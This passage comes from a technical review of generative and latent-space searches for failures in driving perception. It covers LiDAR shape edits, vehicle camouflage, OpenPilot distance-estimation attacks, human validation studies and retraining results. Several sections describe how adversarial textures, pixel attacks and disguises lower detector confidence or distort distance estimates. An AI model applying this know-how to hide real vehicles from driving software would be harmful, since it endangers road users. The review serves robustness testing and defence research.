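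Finding that place involves a step-by-step search, which has no gradient of its own. But the point must stay on the surface, where the signed distance g is zero, and this fixes how it moves when the code changes. With k for the distance along the beam and z for one number in the code:

dk/dz = − (∂g/∂z) / (∂g/∂k)

Suppose raising z lowers g at the surface by 0.2 metres per unit, so the body swells there. The beam hits the surface head-on, so g falls by 1 metre for each metre further along the beam. Then dk/dz = −(−0.2)/(−1) = −0.2, and the laser point moves 0.2 metres closer to the scanner per unit of z. Such movements, combined with the detector's gradients, determine how to change the whole code. A penalty on the squared distance from the starting code keeps the vehicle recognisable.

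The tests added five ordinary cars to 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, at distances of 15 to 50 metres, and used PointPillars, a detector from 2019. Chen and colleagues report the area under the curve of recall against the confidence threshold. This equals the detector's average confidence in the added car, counting a miss as zero.

| Car | Original shape | Random shape at the same distance in the code | Searched shape |
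|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 |
| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 |

The random shapes are a control that the photograph tests by Shetty and colleagues and by Gou and colleagues lacked. They account for only 9% to 19% of the fall, so most of the fall comes from the direction of the search rather than from the shapes being unfamiliar. DeepSDF also produced the original cars, which rules out the decoder's inaccuracies as the cause. The searched shapes kept their effect when the team moved them to other places and scenes.

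Chen and colleagues noticed that cars with a low chassis often fooled the detector, though they give no count. An engineer could respond by collecting more scans of low cars. Moving and turning a car without changing its shape had a smaller effect. For the coupe, searching over position and heading lowered the figure to 0.580, compared with 0.683 for random placements.

SHIFT3D tests single scans, so its results cover only the detector. In the Adv3D-Waabi test, the shapes that most reduced AP barely changed the planned ride, and the same could be true of SHIFT3D's edited objects. A single missed object can have catastrophic results, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a single-scan test can't show which misses would.

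### Image edits chosen by their control cost

A search can also follow the driving cost back to an image's latent code if every step in between is differentiable. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, built such a chain. The decoder of a VAE draws the image, a perception and planning network turns it into waypoints, and a model-predictive controller works out the steering or motor commands that follow them at the lowest cost J. J can combine the effort of the commands with the distance from the intended path. With ν for the original code and ν̄ for the edited one, the search minimises:

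L = −J(ν̄) + κ ‖ν − ν̄‖²

This objective has the same form as the decision-and-distance formula for counterfactual explanations, but control cost replaces the model's decision and κ replaces λ. An edit that shifts the waypoints without raising the control cost of following them does not improve the objective.

The tasks were a toy navigation problem, a robot arm picking up a ball, and an aircraft using a wing-mounted camera to follow a runway's centre line. None involved a road car. In the first two, the search moved obstacles into the intended path, which changed the correct path, so a separate planner had to work out new waypoints. In the runway images, the search blurred the centre line as fog might, which left the correct path unchanged.

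Agarwal and Chinchali mainly used the edited images for training. On night-time runway images, a network trained with them had 89% less waypoint error than one trained with ordinary random changes of brightness, contrast and blur, but its control cost was only 36% lower. As with Adv3D-Waabi, perception error changed much more than the outcome did. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the VAE, unlike the driving network, had already learned from night images.

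The search computes each cost from one image and the plan based on it. The generator doesn't render what the camera would capture after the aircraft moves, so the search tests perception and control together, but not in a closed loop.

### Searching perception errors instead of images

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the image and trains a generator to imitate a detector's mistakes. The generator takes the true positions of all objects and a map of the road, and produces a list of boxes that the detector might have reported, in which objects can be missing, misplaced or invented. It is a conditional VAE with a code of 32 numbers for each real object and for each of 128 spare slots that can become false detections.

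For each scene, the generator also predicts a mean and standard deviation for every number in the code. The search may move each number up to κ standard deviations from its mean. It uses the planner's gradients to bring the planned path closer to another road user, and stops if the two would collide within three seconds.

The team imitated three camera-based detectors on nuScenes and tested a planner trained on human driving. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

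| Detector | Real detections | Imitated detections | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The largest relative rise is 85%, for BEVFormer, but the absolute rise is less than three percentage points. The more informative result is that the errors behind the collisions were, on the whole, no larger than those DETR3D actually made on the same recordings. Whether an error led to a collision depended on which object it affected and in which direction. The errors mostly made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly, sometimes in stationary traffic.

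Even with the real detections, the planned path led to a collision in more than 3% of scenes, which is far too often for a usable car. The planner was a simple prototype. The test is also open loop, meaning it checks one three-second plan against the recorded movements of other road users, whereas a real planner would get new detections long before the three seconds ended. Hanselmann and colleagues also penalise unlikely codes because, as with VATLD's cap, limiting each number in a code separately still allows unlikely combinations.

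EMPERROR can't show what kind of car or lighting would produce a dangerous error. A latent image search can find a look that causes an error, but it doesn't show whether the error is dangerous. A tester could first use EMPERROR to find an error that would cause a collision, then search an appearance code for a look that makes the detector produce that error. None of these studies tried combining the two methods.

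### What developers' generative simulators do

Waabi's 2023 simulator reconstructed places its vehicles had already scanned. Newer simulators can generate the whole scene. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to driving. Genie 3 is a general model that generates interactive 3D environments. The Waymo model produces matching camera images and LiDAR data, and it responds to the car's actions, as a closed loop requires. Waymo says that simulators based purely on reconstruction break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, because they have no data for the new views.

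Engineers can control the Waymo model through driving actions, written prompts and the layout of the scene, which includes the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's examples include an elephant on the road, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a vehicle with furniture balanced on top.

The British developer Wayve has a similar series of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that lets users control the weather, time of day and road layout, as well as the position, heading and size of other road users. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, according to EVMagz. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in December 2025 that GAIA-3 can generate safety-critical "what-if" scenes and vary their look in a controlled way to test robustness.

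In each case, an engineer requests a change, and the simulator shows how the car handles it. Like hand-written simulator settings, this finds only failures that somebody thought to look for. In an automatic search, an algorithm chooses each new edit based on the results of earlier ones. Waymo does not describe such a search. Developers may well run them privately, but a wide range of requested scenes is not evidence that they do.

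A controllable simulator supplies most of what a search needs. GAIA-2 can control the size of other road users, much like the two scaling numbers in Adv3D-Waabi, and Bayesian optimisation could adjust that size without access to the model's gradients. Written prompts are harder to search because there is no obvious way to measure how far "a dusty van" is from "a white van". The amount of computation is another obstacle, since 100 tries in each of 100 scenarios means generating 10,000 drives. Waymo has a more efficient version of its model for long, large-scale simulations, but doesn't say how much computation a drive takes.

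A search would also need a more accurate simulator than requests do, because it favours whatever raises its objective, including the simulator's mistakes. If the generated vehicle changes shape between frames, or its LiDAR points don't match its image, the driving software may fail for a reason that would never arise on a road. Wayve says that early studies found GAIA-3's test results close to those of real driving. That is encouraging for ordinary scenes, but average agreement is weak evidence of accuracy in the extreme cases a search would pick out. Stanford HAI argues in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging such models for safety-critical use.

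## Checks with human judges, physical objects and production vehicles

The most direct way to check whether a generated image is a fair test is to show it to people and ask what they see.

Shetty and colleagues had people judge a mix of 250 real and 250 edited objects from their test of YOLOv3. Judges saw each photograph with a box around the object and a class name, and said whether the object belonged to that class. Three people judged each object, and the majority decided. Shetty and colleagues also added about 10% more objects with shuffled labels to catch judges who accepted everything.

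The judges accepted the label for 99% of the real objects, 93% of the edited ones and 11% of those with shuffled labels. They were evidently paying attention, although the 11% figure rests on only about 50 objects. If judges accept 99% of correct labels and 11% of wrong ones, a 93% acceptance rate means that about 93% of the edited objects kept their class. But shuffled labels are easy to reject because they usually name a very different object, such as a banana instead of a bus. An edited cow that looks somewhat like a horse is harder to judge. If people accept half of the wrong labels in such cases, the share of edited objects that kept their class is about 88%.

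The box and the class name also made the task easier than driving. Someone shown a box around a camouflaged stop sign and the words "stop sign" may agree at once, while a driver could miss the sign. The judges only had to confirm a label, whereas Shetty and colleagues conclude that people can still detect the edited objects correctly.

The photographs came from COCO, so the 93% is an average over everyday objects, not a figure for cars or traffic lights. It also excludes the test sets in which the search moved objects as well as changing their appearance. People might have accepted fewer labels on BDD100k's street scenes, where the search often made drastic changes.

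### What a 7% label error does to a failure rate

Suppose a detector fails on 40 of 100 edited objects, and 7 of the 100 no longer show their original class. Those 7 are probably among the 40, because the search rewards failures and changing an object's class is an easy way to cause one. If so, excluding them lowers the failure rate only from 40% to 35% (33 of 93 valid objects), but about one in six of the reported failures was false.

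The same error matters much more for a better detector. If it fails on 10 of the 100 objects and 7 of those 10 no longer belong to their original class, the true failure rate is 3 in 93, or about 3% instead of 10%.

Changed labels can't explain much of the 18.8-point drop in YOLOv3's mAP. Only about 15% of the objects in those photographs were edited, so a 7% error rate among edited objects affects roughly 1% of all objects. These errors are a bigger problem for an engineer who reviews the failures one by one to find something to fix.

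### Unusual objects in real photographs

When Shetty and colleagues' judges accepted a label, they also rated how typical the object looked for its class, from 1 (very unusual) to 5 (very typical). Most real objects scored 4 or 5, while most edited ones scored between 2 and 3.

In photographs of real objects, the detector's accuracy was above 70% on objects rated 5, but only 35% to 40% on those rated between 1 and 3. No generator had altered these photographs, so blur and pasting errors can't have caused the gap. This supports the test's premise that detectors struggle with objects that look unusual but that people still recognise.

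It doesn't show that unusual colours are the cause. A real object may also look untypical because something partly covers it or because the light is poor. The 35% to 40% figure is less certain than the one for typical objects because few real objects had low ratings. The low ratings of the edited objects are ambiguous too, since a judge might give a 2 to a cow of a rare colour or to an ordinary cow with a smeared head.

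### Judging a disguise without looking for the vehicle

It matters even more whether people would notice the disguised vehicles in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. Fang and colleagues ran two human studies, but neither asked anyone to find a vehicle or say what it was.

In the main study, people saw a photograph with a box around the vehicle, were shown the area it should resemble, and chose which of three edited versions, each from a different method, had the vehicle that best matched that area. The questions came from a pool of 15 COCO photographs and 15 aerial ones. When the vehicle had to match its immediate surroundings, people chose the new method 53.1% of the time, Diff-PGD 36.5% and AdvCAM 10.4%. When it had to match a common scene element, such as grass, the shares were 85.3%, 11.7% and 3.0%.

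The other study, in the appendix, compared the full method with versions that lacked one of its training losses or one of its two stages. People chose the vehicle that looked most natural in the scene. They preferred the full method in 94.6% of cases on COCO and 71.4% on the aerial photographs.

Fang and colleagues use these results as evidence of "stealthiness", which is reasonable for comparing disguises. For a tester, though, the stealthiest version may be the weakest evidence of a fault in the detector, because people may miss the vehicle too.

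A recognition test would be simple to run. A tester could show people each photograph for a second or two, without a box, and ask them to point to any vehicles. The tester could then repeat this with the original photographs and with vehicles restyled without the detector. The click test in *GANmouflage* works much like this.

### Automatic checks compared with human judgement

Checking thousands of images by hand is expensive, so researchers have built automatic validators. Riccio and Tonella compared the judgments of two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle, with those of people. Both validators pass an image through a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier under test. The VAE is worse at rebuilding images that differ from its training data, so a large error suggests that the image doesn't belong with that data.

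The validators set the limit differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images, and in this study its limit was set to reject 0.01% of those images. DAIV uses the limit that best separates the training images from a set of foreign images, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier.

Riccio and Tonella's study covered five test generators and 220 human judges, with two judges per image. They excluded images on which the two judges disagreed. On the rest, the validators matched human judgement 78% of the time.

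The detailed counts are discouraging for latent searches. Two of the five generators, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, make their changes inside a generative model. People rejected 26 of the images from these two, and both validators accepted all 26. This isn't so surprising, because the generative model and the validator learn from similar images. An image made of familiar parts can pass even if the whole makes no sense. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image from every generator, so their 87% agreement with people is just the share of images that people accepted.

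The validators also rejected images that people could read easily. DeepXplore, a generator that changes pixels, often produced digits whose background was not fully black. Of 93 such images, DAIV wrongly rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60. A validator like this might also reject a matte brown car because the training data contained none, which would defeat the purpose of testing rare looks.

Neither validator checks whether an edited image keeps its original class. *XMutant* (2025), a later test generator, uses SelfOracle because of its reported agreement with people, but also uses human assessors to check validity and labels.

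In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used only human judges to check the generated images, partly because automatic validators do not check whether an image's label has changed. They ran the same genetic search on the latent codes of a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion, then asked 364 people about the images that had made a classifier fail. Two people judged each image, either choosing a class from a list or answering that it showed none of the listed classes.

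The table gives results for the smaller of two search steps. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. An image was usable if both judges considered it valid and it still showed the original class.

| Images and generator | Caused a failure | Valid to both judges | Also kept its class | Usable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VAE | 32 | 17 | 5 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, GAN | 46 | 21 | 4 | 9 |
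| CIFAR-10, diffusion | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37 |
| Teddy bears, GAN | 85 | 63 | 23 | 27 |
| Teddy bears, diffusion | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45 |
| Pizzas, GAN | 87 | 77 | 36 | 41 |
| Pizzas, diffusion | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92 |

The diffusion model did best on these images, but with the same search, its share of usable images was twice as high for pizzas as for teddy bears. Some of the labels may have been lost because Maryam and colleagues made the model follow its text prompt less strictly during the search than when it generated the starting image, which would make it easier for an image to stop looking like a teddy bear.

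Shetty and colleagues' 93% is much higher than most of these figures. Keeping the object's shape and mixing only real appearances probably helped, but their judging rule was also more lenient. If each person independently recognises an edited object with probability 0.8, a majority of three will accept it 90% of the time, while two people will both accept it only 64% of the time. Confirming a given label is also easier than choosing one from a list.

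A compromise is to let software decide the easy cases and send the rest to a person. Ghobari and colleagues train a small classifier on 13 measures of how an edited image differs from its original, from pixel error to differences in segmentation. They keep the classifier's high-confidence verdicts, have a person judge a batch of the others, then retrain the classifier on those answers and run it again.

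The method averaged 97% accuracy on power-grid photographs with artificial fog, rain and snow, and on a public dataset. Precision was 96.7% and recall 99.5%, so most of the remaining errors were invalid images accepted as valid. The method also needs some human judgments to start from. In the comparison with earlier validators, people had already judged at least a quarter of the images.

### A validator for driving images

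Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested a check on whether image edits preserve the road. They used diffusion models to give simulator images new weather, seasons or surroundings. A segmentation network then marked the road in the original and edited images, and the check accepted the edited image if the two road areas scored at least 0.9 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

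People compared the road in 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The validator agreed with people on 68 of the 87 pairs, or 78%. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 23 pairs in which people saw a different road, or 13%. Baresi and colleagues emphasise a lower figure of 3%, which is the share of all 87 pairs that it wrongly accepted. The validator was also rather strict, since 16 of the 36 pairs it rejected were fine. Testers can probably tolerate these wrong rejections, because they can generate more images.

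This check covers only the road, so a car could disappear without affecting the result. A similar check for cars could compare a car's outline before and after the edit. But the segmentation network might fail on the same odd colour as the detector, and the validator would then discard the images that reveal the detector's fault.

Baresi and colleagues also had people rate the images for realism. Images from InstructPix2Pix, which redraws the whole picture from a written instruction, looked less realistic than those from a method that kept the original road pixels, and they caused many more failures. In the conditions furthest from the training data, the DAVE-2 driving network left its lane 66 times and collided 8 times when given InstructPix2Pix images, compared with 7 and 3 times when given the other method's images. Baresi and colleagues suggest the lower realism as one reason. If so,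 a generator can appear to be a better test because its images are less realistic.

### Projected and printed vehicles

People can judge whether an image still shows a car, but not whether the failure would still occur with real light and a real camera. Fang and colleagues tested this by projecting images onto small 3D-printed models, using a model car for the aerial photographs and models of reconstructed scenes for the COCO photographs. They projected the original photograph onto the model and took a picture, edited that picture with their trained network, then projected the edited picture onto the model and took a second picture.

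Projecting the original photographs hardly changed Faster R-CNN's confidence, so the set-up itself had little effect on detection. With the disguised vehicles, confidence fell below the detection threshold in all 15 trials, nine with aerial photographs and six with COCO photographs.

The detection thresholds were high, at 0.948 for the aerial photographs and 0.806 for COCO. Fang and colleagues chose them because they gave the best balance of precision and recall on validation images. For the three COCO vehicles that imitated their immediate surroundings, they report only that confidence was below 0.71, so some of these might count as detected at a threshold of 0.5. Even with 15 successes out of 15, the true success rate could be about 82%.

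The trials varied little besides the scene and the disguise. The camera stayed close to the projector, nothing moved, and the room was nearly dark. The model cars were 18 centimetres long, about one twenty-fifth the length of a real car. A projector adds light to a surface, whereas paint reflects the light that falls on it, so these trials can't show how a painted car would look in daylight. They also lacked the digital test's control, in which vehicles were restyled without the detector.

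Adv3D-NeRF provides even less evidence. Li and colleagues list extensive real-world experiments among its contributions, but the paper only refers to a supplementary video and doesn't give the number of trials, the distances, the lighting or a success rate. A video can show that an effect occurred, but not how often it failed to occur. The mismatched lighting on the rendered vehicles could also mean that the effect is weaker on a real road.

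Distance and angle need particular attention in any full-size trial because both mattered for the AdvMTO traffic cone in simulation. In a convincing trial, a car would drive past the object several times in different light, then repeat every pass with an ordinarily painted one.

### Production software and failures on the road

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai that people use on the road. OpenPilot's Supercombo network takes camera images and estimates, among other things, the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the pixels of that vehicle in recorded videos and measured how much the estimate changed.

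| Change to the vehicle's pixels | Average error, 0–20 m | Average error, 20–40 m | Average error, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.14 m |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 4.65 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 m | 6.73 m | 6.83 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.49 m |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack updates its pattern from frame to frame. A positive error means the vehicle seems further away than in the unaltered video, which is the dangerous direction because a car that follows the estimate may brake too late. The errors were largest at close range, where the altered vehicle fills more of the image.

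Chen and colleagues also tested YOLOv8 on photographs of stop signs. Its mAP was 70.5% with random noise, 72.7% with FGSM and 95.1% with Auto-PGD. It's odd that random noise lowered mAP more than an optimised attack, and the changes may not have been equally strong, so these results are weak evidence of which kind of attack is more dangerous.

Cleaning the images helped in some cases. At distances within 20 metres, a diffusion model that repaired each frame reduced the error caused by Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 4.98 metres. But it took one to two seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. Randomly resizing and padding the images was much faster and reduced the same error to 5.04 metres, but at 60 to 80 metres it made the network underestimate the distance by more than 21 metres.

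These results come from open-loop tests of a production network, and nobody drove a car in the experiment. The edits were pixel patterns rather than changes to a latent code, so they don't show how Supercombo would handle a car of an unusual colour. Bosch's use of VATLD on production traffic-light detectors is more relevant to that question, but the results are confidential.

None of these studies links a failure found in a latent space to a recorded failure on the road. To make that link, investigators of a crash involving an unusual-looking vehicle would need the sensor recording and the software's detections from the moments before it. These would show whether perception missed the vehicle or the planner failed to respond to it. If perception missed it, they could use a generator to give the vehicle an ordinary colour in the same recording and run the software again. If the detector found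 the recoloured vehicle but still missed the same vehicle redrawn in its original colour, the vehicle's appearance would be a likely cause.

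## Retraining on the generated cases

If a search shows that a detector misses dark traffic lights, its developers can train it on more of them. They run the search on training photographs, so every edited object already has a box and a class. They mix the edited photographs with real ones and fine-tune the detector (train it further from its existing weights). Then they measure AP on real photographs that they did not use in the search or the training.

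A higher AP may come from the extra training rather than the edits, so a fair comparison needs a control that gets the same amount of fine-tuning on real photographs alone. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on nuScenes. With the usual amount of training on real images, a detector had an mAP of 34.5. Earlier methods that added generated images had reached 35.4 to 38.1, but with twice as much training. Doubling the training on real images alone raised mAP to 38.4, higher than any of those methods. The paper's own method, which inserts 3D objects into real driving video, beat real data alone by 1.6 points with the usual training but by only 0.3 points with twice as much.

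Ideally, the search would also continue during training. With θ for the detector's weights, the aim is:

minimise E[ max L( f_θ( x ⊕ G(z) ), y ) ] over θ, where each maximum is over z ∈ V

The maximum is the latent search for one object, and E is the average over the training objects. Whenever the detector's weights change, the worst latent code may change too. Repeating the search at every training step is feasible with pixel noise, but very slow when the search has to run a generator. Most of the studies here therefore store a set of edited images and train on those. These images were hard for the old detector, but the retrained one may handle them easily and still fail on images found by a new search.

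Training images can also be generated without a search. In *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2019) trained an AttGAN to turn daytime crops of cars and traffic signs into night-time ones and the reverse. A continuous input sets how far the image moves between day and night. Their dataset, BDD++, includes 54,563 generated night-time cars, compared with 19,178 real ones. Mukherjee and colleagues did not look for settings that made a detector fail or train a detector on the images.

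### Four rounds of repainting for YOLOv3

Shetty and colleagues used the search to repaint an object in each suitable COCO training photograph so that YOLOv3 did worse on it. They then fine-tuned the last two layers of the network for 50 epochs on the real and edited photographs, and fine-tuned a control in the same way on the real photographs alone.

The table gives mAP in per cent on three sets of real test images. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs like COCO's, and UnRel shows objects in unusual relationships and settings. The detector was not trained on either.

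| Data used for fine-tuning | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.1 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Real photographs only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Search without the template constraint | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Object replaced with the worst template | 46.2 | 66.8 | 39.2 |
| Objects swapped without a search (PSIS) | 46.7 | 67.5 | 39.8 |
| Search, one object | 46.7 | 67.3 | 39.4 |
| Search, two objects | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
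| Search, two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and search, two objects | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

The four-round version repeats the search on the retrained detector after each round, then trains it again. It gained 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8 points over the detector without fine-tuning, and 0.9, 0.8 and 2.0 points over the real-only control. The comparison with the control may still favour the search, because the paper describes no control with four rounds of real photographs. A single round with two objects is a better match for the control, and it gained 0.7, 0.5 and 1.0 points.

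Retraining on cases from the search without the template constraint made the detector worse than the control on all three test sets. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic images that such a search often produces. Replacing each object with the template that most increased the detector's loss had almost no effect, probably because a whole object from another photograph often doesn't fit the scene. Searching within the convex hull of templates therefore matters for training as well as testing.

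The table gives less support to the search itself. PSIS swaps objects of similar shape between photographs without targeting the detector's weaknesses, and it did as well as the one-object search or slightly better. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of standard image changes to the whole photograph, almost matched four rounds of the search. AutoAugment worked better with the search than alone, so the detector seems to learn partly different things from the two.

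Editing more objects per image isn't always better. Five rounds of retraining with one edited object per image raised the mAP of a YOLOv3 trained on Pascal VOC from 74.0 to 75.0 on VOC and from 42.9 to 45.0 on UnRel. With two edited objects, mAP on VOC stayed at 74.0. VOC photographs often contain only one object, so the second edited object had to go somewhere it didn't belong.

### Why street scenes needed a different search

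The gains were smaller on driving photographs. Shetty and colleagues fine-tuned a version of YOLOv3 for BDD100k and also tested it on D2-City, a set of dashcam recordings from Chinese cities.

| Data used for fine-tuning | λ | BDD100k mAP (%) | D2-City mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | – | 50.7 | 34.7 |
| Appearance edits | 0.5 | 50.8 | 34.6 |
| Appearance edits | 1 | 51.4 | 35.1 |
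| Appearance and position edits | 1 | 51.2 | 35.0 |

With λ at 0.5, the search looks for edits that change the object's class as well as hide it. BDD100k has few classes and they are very different, so these edits distorted the objects drastically, and training on them was hardly better than training on real photographs. With λ at 1, the search only looks for edits that hide the object. These edits were more realistic, and training on them raised mAP by 0.7 points on BDD100k and 0.4 on D2-City.

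Moving the objects didn't help either. Shetty and colleagues conclude that in structured scenes it is better to edit objects where they are. A frisbee can be almost anywhere in a photograph, but a car moved a short way across the image may end up on the pavement or be the wrong size for its distance. The evidence is thin, though, because the two versions differ by only 0.2 and 0.1 points, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

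The synthesizer may also have limited the gains. It had been trained only on COCO, whose labels include the object outlines it needs, and it couldn't generate BDD100k's "rider" class. It still generated objects at 128×128 pixels, while the detector's input was now 1248×704, so large nearby cars would have looked blurred.

### Retraining the traffic-light detector

Gou and colleagues fine-tuned their SSD detector on lights that VATLD's search had generated and the detector had missed. They randomly split the 6,803 lights into 3,401 for training and validation and 3,402 for testing.

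The Bosch experts had found that the detector was weakest on dark lights of ambiguous colour, so for a second version they ran the search five more times on each training light of this kind. Each time, they froze the two latent dimensions for colour ambiguity and darkness, along with three others chosen at random, to keep the search from pushing every light towards the same dark, ambiguous look. These searches added 1,242 lights to the existing 3,401.

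The table gives AP as a fraction. The figures after fine-tuning are averages of five runs.

| Test lights | Before | All generated lights | With expert-guided lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, overall | 0.478 | 0.504 | 0.518 |
| Real, green | 0.752 | 0.732 | 0.716 |
| Real, yellow | 0.560 | 0.682 | 0.758 |
| Real, red | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| Generated, overall | 0.368 | 0.528 | 0.564 |

The improvement on real lights comes entirely from yellow lights. The overall figure matches the average of four classes (green, yellow, red and "off") if "off" counts as zero: (0.752 + 0.560 + 0.599 + 0) / 4 = 0.478. With the expert-guided lights, the gain on yellow adds 0.050 to this average and the loss on green subtracts 0.009. Yellow lights were under-represented in the training data, and if they are also rare on the road, a detector with these scores could find fewer lights in total than before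 retraining.

Gou and colleagues do not report a control model fine-tuned only on real lights, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. They also tried a set of 940 lights made without a search, by sampling codes for bright red and yellow lights. Training on this set raised overall AP to 0.493, with more than half the gain from the 3,401 searched lights. It also raised AP on red lights to 0.643, which neither set of searched lights did. But the experts had chosen those codes after comparing the training lights with the test lights, so the test set was not independent of the training data.

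The benefit of the experts' guidance on real lights is also uncertain. Overall AP was 0.014 higher with guidance, but scores varied by about that much between runs, and the expert-guided training set was more than a third larger. The difference is clearer on generated lights, where it was 0.036.

### Training and testing with the same generator

The original detector scored an AP of 0.368 on the generated lights even though the search had kept only lights that the detector missed, probably because the search and AP count misses differently. In the search, any confidence below 0.5 is a miss, while AP normally includes boxes with lower confidence and depends on how they rank. Suppose two edited lights have confidences of 0.49 and 0.45, and the only wrong box has 0.30. Both lights count as missed in the search, but AP is 1 because both correct boxes rank above the wrong one. The photographs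 can also contain unedited lights, which the detector may have found.

The rise from 0.368 to 0.564 is much harder to interpret. The same VAE generated the training and test lights, and its slight blur may be recognisable. A detector could raise its score by learning that a blurred patch in a sharp photograph is probably a traffic light, which would be useless on the road. The training and test sets also share street photographs, because the random split was by light rather than by photograph. Both sets came from a search against the old detector, so the score can't show whether the new one has weaknesses of its own.

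A tester could separate these effects by fine-tuning another copy of the detector on lights that the VAE has redrawn without edits. If this copy's AP on the searched lights rose almost as much as the first copy's, the improvement would come mainly from learning the VAE's style.

A small trial with SHIFT3D, the search over LiDAR vehicle shapes, comes close to this check. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 2019 PointPillars detector for one epoch on 2,000 scenes that contained searched cars, then tested it on 500 others. Its average confidence in the searched cars rose from 0.482 to 0.514. Its confidence in ordinary cars from the same generator also rose, from 0.751 to 0.774, so the gap between the two only narrowed from 0.269 to 0.260. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the detector adapting to inserted cars in general. Results on unedited Waymo scans stayed nearly the same.

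The same pattern can appear without a learned generator. When *TigAug* retrained traffic-light detectors on photographs edited with hand-written rules, mAP rose by 46%, to 0.608, on edited test photographs but only slightly on the original ones.

### A new texture after retraining

Adv3D-NeRF provides the most direct test of whether retraining protects a detector from a new case. Li and colleagues rendered a vehicle in many positions, always with the same optimised texture, and pasted it into a random 30% of the training images.

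| Validation images | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|
| Without an added vehicle | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| Vehicle with the texture used in training | 0.132 | 0.181 |
| Vehicle with a new texture | – | 0.130 |

The retrained detector did better against the texture it had trained on. Against a new texture optimised in the same way, it did no better than the original detector had against the old one. Li and colleagues attribute this to keeping the texture fixed during training, which they did because a new search at every step would have taken too much computation. They don't say whether they optimised the new texture on the original detector or the retrained one. If they used the original, the result is even more discouraging, because the new texture wasn't optimised against the retrained detector.

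The gain of 0.007 without an added vehicle is too small to mean much, since it appears to come from a single run. It's also unclear which detector this was. Its score of 0.132 with the trained texture matches BEVDet's in the main test, but it scored 0.248 on the original images, while BEVDet scored 0.307.

### Real gains and protection compared

| Method and detector | Real test data | Generated cases from the same source | New search after retraining |
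|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted objects, YOLOv3 on BDD100k | 50.7% → 51.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| VATLD with expert guidance, SSD | 0.478 → 0.518 | 0.368 → 0.564 | Not reported |
| Adv3D-NeRF, detector not named | 0.248 → 0.255 | 0.132 → 0.181 | 0.130 with a new texture |

Only YOLOv3 has a control that uses only real data, so its 0.7-point gain on real data is the most trustworthy here, though also among the smallest. VATLD gained about five times as much on generated cases as on real data, and Adv3D-NeRF about seven times as much. Reporting only the results on generated cases would therefore greatly overstate the improvement on real data.

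There is little sign that retraining makes the next search harder. The Adv3D-NeRF result is negative, but it is only one result. The four rounds on COCO provide some indirect evidence that the retrained YOLOv3 still had failures to find, because each new search produced photographs that were still useful for training. Shetty and colleagues could have measured whether the searches got harder by reporting how far each one lowered mAP, but they give only the results on real photographs.

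### Random, prompted and targeted edits since 2025

Most recent studies that retrain on generated driving scenes choose their edits at random, from a prompt, or by targeting kinds of scene that the model is known to handle badly, rather than by adversarial search.

*LangDriveCTRL* (2025) describes a random version. It adds 8,000 edited frames, in which new vehicles replace existing ones, to 8,000 real Waymo frames. BEVFormer's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.3 rose from 0.121 to 0.134. In a similar test, *HorizonForge* (2026) reports that removing vehicles at random raised AP to 0.136. Removing vehicles can't show the detector any new cars, so at least some of this gain must come from something else, such as more varied surroundings or more training.

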